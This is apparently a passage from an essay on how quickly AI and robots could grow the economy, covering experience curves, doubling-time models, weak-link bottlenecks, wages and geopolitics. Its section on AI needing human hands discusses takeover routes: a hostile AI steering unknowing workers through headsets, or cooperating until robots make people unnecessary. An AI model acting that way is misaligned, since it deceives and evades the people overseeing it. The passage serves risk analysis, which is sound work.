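The payback method also fails to measure how fast an automated economy could grow. In the first part of his series, Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. Yet he finds that a fully automated economy would take about a year to double, because it also has to copy its power stations, buildings and machine tools.

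### How quickly would growth speed up?

If robot technology never improved, the number of robots would grow at a constant rate. Davidson and Hadshar argue that growth would speed up, because halving the cost of a robot lets the same factories make twice as many. The number of doublings in cumulative production needed to halve the cost is

n = ln(2) / −ln(1 − L)

where L is the learning rate. They say that they have no trustworthy data for robots, so they borrow figures from elsewhere. Halving the cost took 1 to 10 doublings in chemicals, 1 to 2.5 in computer hardware, 2 to 10 in energy and about 3 in the economy as a whole. They also list ARK Invest's figure for robots, a single doubling, which is the 50% learning rate that failed as a forecast. They conclude that robots will probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubles, which corresponds to learning rates from 50% down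 to 13%.

The table reworks this step under the assumption that the first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes a fraction L less time than the one before, where L is the learning rate. The nth doubling then ends after (1 − (1 − L)^n)/L years.

| Learning rate | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for a thousandfold increase | Doubling time after a billionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
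| 0% | Never halves | 10 years | 1 year |
| 10% | 6.6 | 6.5 years | 16 days |
| 20% | 3.1 | 4.5 years | 11 hours |
| 50% | 1 | 2 years | 0.03 seconds |

At the learning rate of about 22% for industrial arms, costs halve after 2.8 doublings of cumulative production. At the 13% rate for Unitree's four-legged robots, they halve after 5. Both figures fall within Davidson and Hadshar's range, but at the 7% rate for Unitree's humanoids, halving costs takes nearly ten doublings.

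The length of the first doubling matters as much as the learning rate. If the first doubling takes three years instead of one, all the times in the table triple, and a thousandfold increase at a 20% learning rate takes more than 13 years.

The last column shows that no experience curve could hold through a billionfold increase, because no factory will copy itself in 0.03 seconds. Davidson and Hadshar think the Earth could support roughly that increase if humanoids ran on 5% of its sunlight. They suggest an eventual limit of days or weeks, based on fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks.

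### Do past cost curves apply to a robot economy?

The borrowed figures for the whole economy, farming and computer chips count research spending rather than production, so using them for robots assumes that research spending doubles whenever the number of robots does.

Experience also explains only part of the fall in costs, as the American wartime data suggested. If the number of robots doubled every year, progress elsewhere in the economy would have little time to add to the savings between doublings. After allowing for a time trend, the learning rate for wartime unit costs was 4%, and at that rate costs halve only after 17 doublings. AI could also speed up progress elsewhere, but an experience curve cannot show by how much.

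A more serious problem is that manufacturers have often cut costs by replacing workers with machines, which saves wages but uses more equipment for each unit of output. A robot economy has plenty of labour but is short of equipment, so it gains little from this kind of progress. Binder estimated how fast the American economy could have grown at various dates if labour had been free and owners had reinvested everything. The estimated rate fell by more than half between 1947 and 2017, even though technology improved greatly. Falling costs therefore do not guarantee that machines can reproduce themselves faster.

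Construction time weakens the link further. Suppose that machines produce a times their own value each year, and that new machines start work after a delay of τ years. In Binder's simplest model, the growth rate g then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With *a* equal to 1 and a delay of six months, output doubles in about a year. If machines become ten times cheaper to make, *a* rises to 10 and the doubling time falls to about three months. Davidson and Hadshar's rule would give five weeks. AI could also shorten the delay, but it would still take time for concrete to harden and for chip factories to reduce their defect rates.

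Energy also limits how fast a robot economy could grow. One reader of the essay pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another, so a robot economy powered by today's panels could not double faster than that. Others replied that some plants double within days, so physics allows a faster pace. Both can be right, since the first point is about the early doublings and the second is about much later technology.

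### Could abundant AI research steepen the curves?

Every past experience curve reflects the work of human engineers. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman argues that AI would raise the number of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs from millions to the equivalent of billions or trillions. That increase would probably affect the rate of progress.

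In the discussion under *The industrial explosion*, an author and a reader debated whether superintelligence would lower robot costs once or permanently steepen the curve along which they fall. The author suggested that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each robot built. This would have the same effect as having already built ten times as many robots, so at a 20% learning rate it would cut the cost roughly in half once, and costs would then follow the old curve again. The reader replied that better engineers can skip trial and error. For example, a modern team can build a sound rope bridge at the first attempt, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. The author conceded that if AI found much better ways of organising research, the gain could look like a permanently steeper curve.

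Neither side had data, and the design-complexity model described earlier gives some support to both.

Some readers thought the industrial explosion would happen faster than Davidson and Hadshar's essay predicts. One proposed replacing metal robots with engineered organisms the size of fruit flies. If a thousand of these doubled in number every two days, they would reach the mass of 10 billion 100 kg robots in about 100 days, and would then merge into larger working bodies. Other readers objected that nobody knows whether such organisms are possible, and that designing them would take an AI so advanced that the industrial explosion would no longer matter. Part of this dispute is about how capable the AI is, since Davidson and Hadshar assume plenty of AI at the level of top human experts but no stronger.

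### Can the whole economy double every year?

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and its output went into more machines, power stations and factories. He avoids experience curves by assuming that technology stays fixed. His data come from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others.

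The detailed results come from the first part of his series. They are for factories that run around the clock except for normal maintenance, and each row adds an assumption to the rows above.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 months |
| Robots and chips replace workers at a realistic cost | 11 months |
| Mining gets harder and fossil fuels run short | 12 months |
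| Construction and delivery take time | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

At today's working hours, making both robots and computing ten times more expensive would lengthen this economy's doubling time only from 1.2 years to 2.1. Robot prices may therefore matter much more for when an industrial explosion begins than for how fast it goes.

Growth would be slower at the start, because today's economy makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods. In the second part of the series, Binder finds that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, and that the next doubling would take about half as long. He later gets the eventual doubling time down to four to eight months by choosing existing production methods that suit cheap labour.

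All of this depends on full automation. A note posted with a copy of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) fairly objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says little about how likely it is. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, since people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. If so, the gap between cognitive and physical ability would be short, and most of the delay would come from building the robots. But the machines he mentions mostly did work where sending a person was impossible or dangerous, so they did not have to match a worker's speed or cost. Current robots' trouble with cloth, nuts and worn-out hands suggests that better control alone may not be enough.

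### Weak links

Many economists expect much slower growth because the tasks AI cannot do would limit total output. Suppose a workshop spends one hour planning each order and two hours making it. If AI makes the planning instantaneous, the workshop can fill 1.5 times as many orders. After that, output grows only as fast as the manual work speeds up.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole economy. If tasks that account for a share s of national income become unlimited and free, output is multiplied by

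(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, and if it is 1, unlimited output of any task would make total output unlimited. The workshop corresponds to a σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3 and assume that cognitive work earns a third of national income.

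Their calculation leaves the displaced office workers idle, although their full model lets workers move. The last column below adds the gain if they all take manual jobs and each does as much work as an existing manual worker. It assumes that manual workers and the owners of capital each earn another third of income.

| σ | Output if office workers stay idle | Output if they all do manual work |
|---|---|---|
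| 0.3 | 1.19x | 1.48x |
| 0.5 | 1.5x | 2x |
| 0.75 | 3.4x | 4.7x |

Even the larger gains are small for an economy with unlimited thinking, and all are far below the tenfold increase that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed labour. But the table holds the number and quality of machines fixed, and over time better planning would increase both.

In Jones and Tonetti's long-run simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income heads towards infinity before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. They build on a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) that also allowed explosive growth once AI had fully automated both production and research.

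These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. In their fast case, machines improve 9.5% a year faster than people. That is close to the rate at which the quality-adjusted price of robot arms fell between 1990 and 2005, but far slower than the fall in the cost of a fixed level of language-model capability. The simulations therefore seem a better guide to physical work than to office work. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, predicts at least 30% growth by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner.

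*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, so output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good answer if those workers can do the remaining task, but not if the task takes years of training or customers want a particular person to do it.

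Both sides agree that growth could explode once machines can do everything needed to make more machines, so the main question is how long the last physical tasks will take to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in every kind of work, so they doubt that either explosion will come soon. Binder replies that slow adoption only postpones the explosion. But a delay of a decade or two would matter a great deal to people living through it.

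### Wages and jobs during the gap

Between the two explosions, office workers would compete with cheap AI while manual workers remained scarce. Davidson and Hadshar think manual wages could rise then, but they are less sure of this if many office workers switch to manual jobs.

In the weak-links formula, with σ at 0.3 and the amount of machinery fixed, manual wages rise by 78% if displaced office workers stay out of manual work and fall by 63% if they all move into it. With σ at 0.5, wages more than double in the first case and stay the same in the second. The actual outcome would probably lie between these extremes, because a former accountant may need years to qualify as an electrician but could start in a warehouse within weeks. Pay might then rise in licensed trades and fall in jobs that anyone can learn quickly.

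An investment boom would push wages up. Binder expects investors to bid for machinery and construction workers, and thinks factories might employ more people during the boom. Physical goods would also cost more at first, so an office worker who lost a job could face higher living costs while some builders got large raises. Manual workers would lose this advantage once robots could do the building too.

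### AI that still needs human hands

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra describes self-sufficient AI as having enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to maintain itself and keep growing without human labour. PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*, a summary of the debate, reports that she thinks this is likely within 10 years. Her opponent, Timothy B. Lee, thinks it could take 50 or more, citing slow progress in robots and driverless cars.

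Until robots can do the physical work, an AI that killed or disabled most people would also lose the workers who repair its power lines and make its chips. This gives even a hostile AI a reason to keep people alive, and gives people some power to refuse its demands. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to an AI takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure, so a slower industrial explosion should mean a later takeover.

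An AI's dependence on people for physical work offers only limited protection, however. If millions of workers follow an AI's instructions through headsets, it can get physical work done without robots, and a worker who fits one part may not know what the finished machine is for. An AI could also cooperate until robots made people unnecessary. And depending on people doesn't stop criminals from misusing AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make some dangers arrive sooner, since damage to one essential link, such as the financial system, can harm everything that relies on it.

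A gap of several years would give governments time to respond, for example by requiring human-controlled shutdowns for robot factories before many exist. But AI would keep improving during those years, and people might become less able to check its work. The extra time would help most if governments acted early, while they could still do without the systems they were regulating.

Full automation would also give people less power over their governments. Binder points out that states have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep rulers accountable. A government with robot factories and robot weapons would need its citizens much less, as is already true of some governments funded by oil.

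### The advantage of a large robot industry

Countries with many robot factories would start the industrial explosion with a lead. If output doubles every year, a country with four times as much robot industry is two years ahead, so a rival would need capable AI two years earlier to catch up. If output doubles only every four years, the same advantage is an eight-year lead. The more slowly robots multiply, the more the existing industrial base matters compared with a lead in AI.

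A gap between cognitive and physical automation would favour China, which installs most of the world's new industrial robots and can build robot factories much faster than most Western countries. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI and still achieve industrial dominance. That would be easier if the state could copy or buy the leading AI within a few months, and harder if the leader kept its best models to itself and used them to design better factories.

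Binder argues that if one country bans robot factories, investors will build them elsewhere, and that even an agreement between the United States and China to ban them would have to bind every other country able to obtain the technology. Slow early growth would make such an agreement somewhat easier, because a country that paused for a year to check its rivals' compliance would fall less far behind.

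### An intelligence explosion that does not wait for robots

AI research needs computers but little physical labour. One reader of *The industrial explosion* expected better algorithms alone to produce a superintelligence on existing chips. Such an AI might then find a faster way to expand industry than human labour or ordinary robots, which would make forecasts based on today's robot prices irrelevant.

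Another reader doubted that existing chips would be enough. Weak links limit research too, because new ideas need testing, and computing for experiments was already the main cost in most of METR's agent runs. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while their supply of chips grew only a few-fold a year, most of them would spend their time waiting for experiments or looking for ways to avoid running them. Building more chips takes factories and power stations, so the intelligence explosion would again depend on the physical economy.

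The effect of slow physical automation on takeoff therefore depends on how far research can go on a fixed supply of chips. If research can advance only a little, slow physical automation would hold back both explosions. If it can advance a long way, AI could become far more capable than people while robots were still rare, and the years before robots replaced manual workers would give no extra time to make that AI safe.
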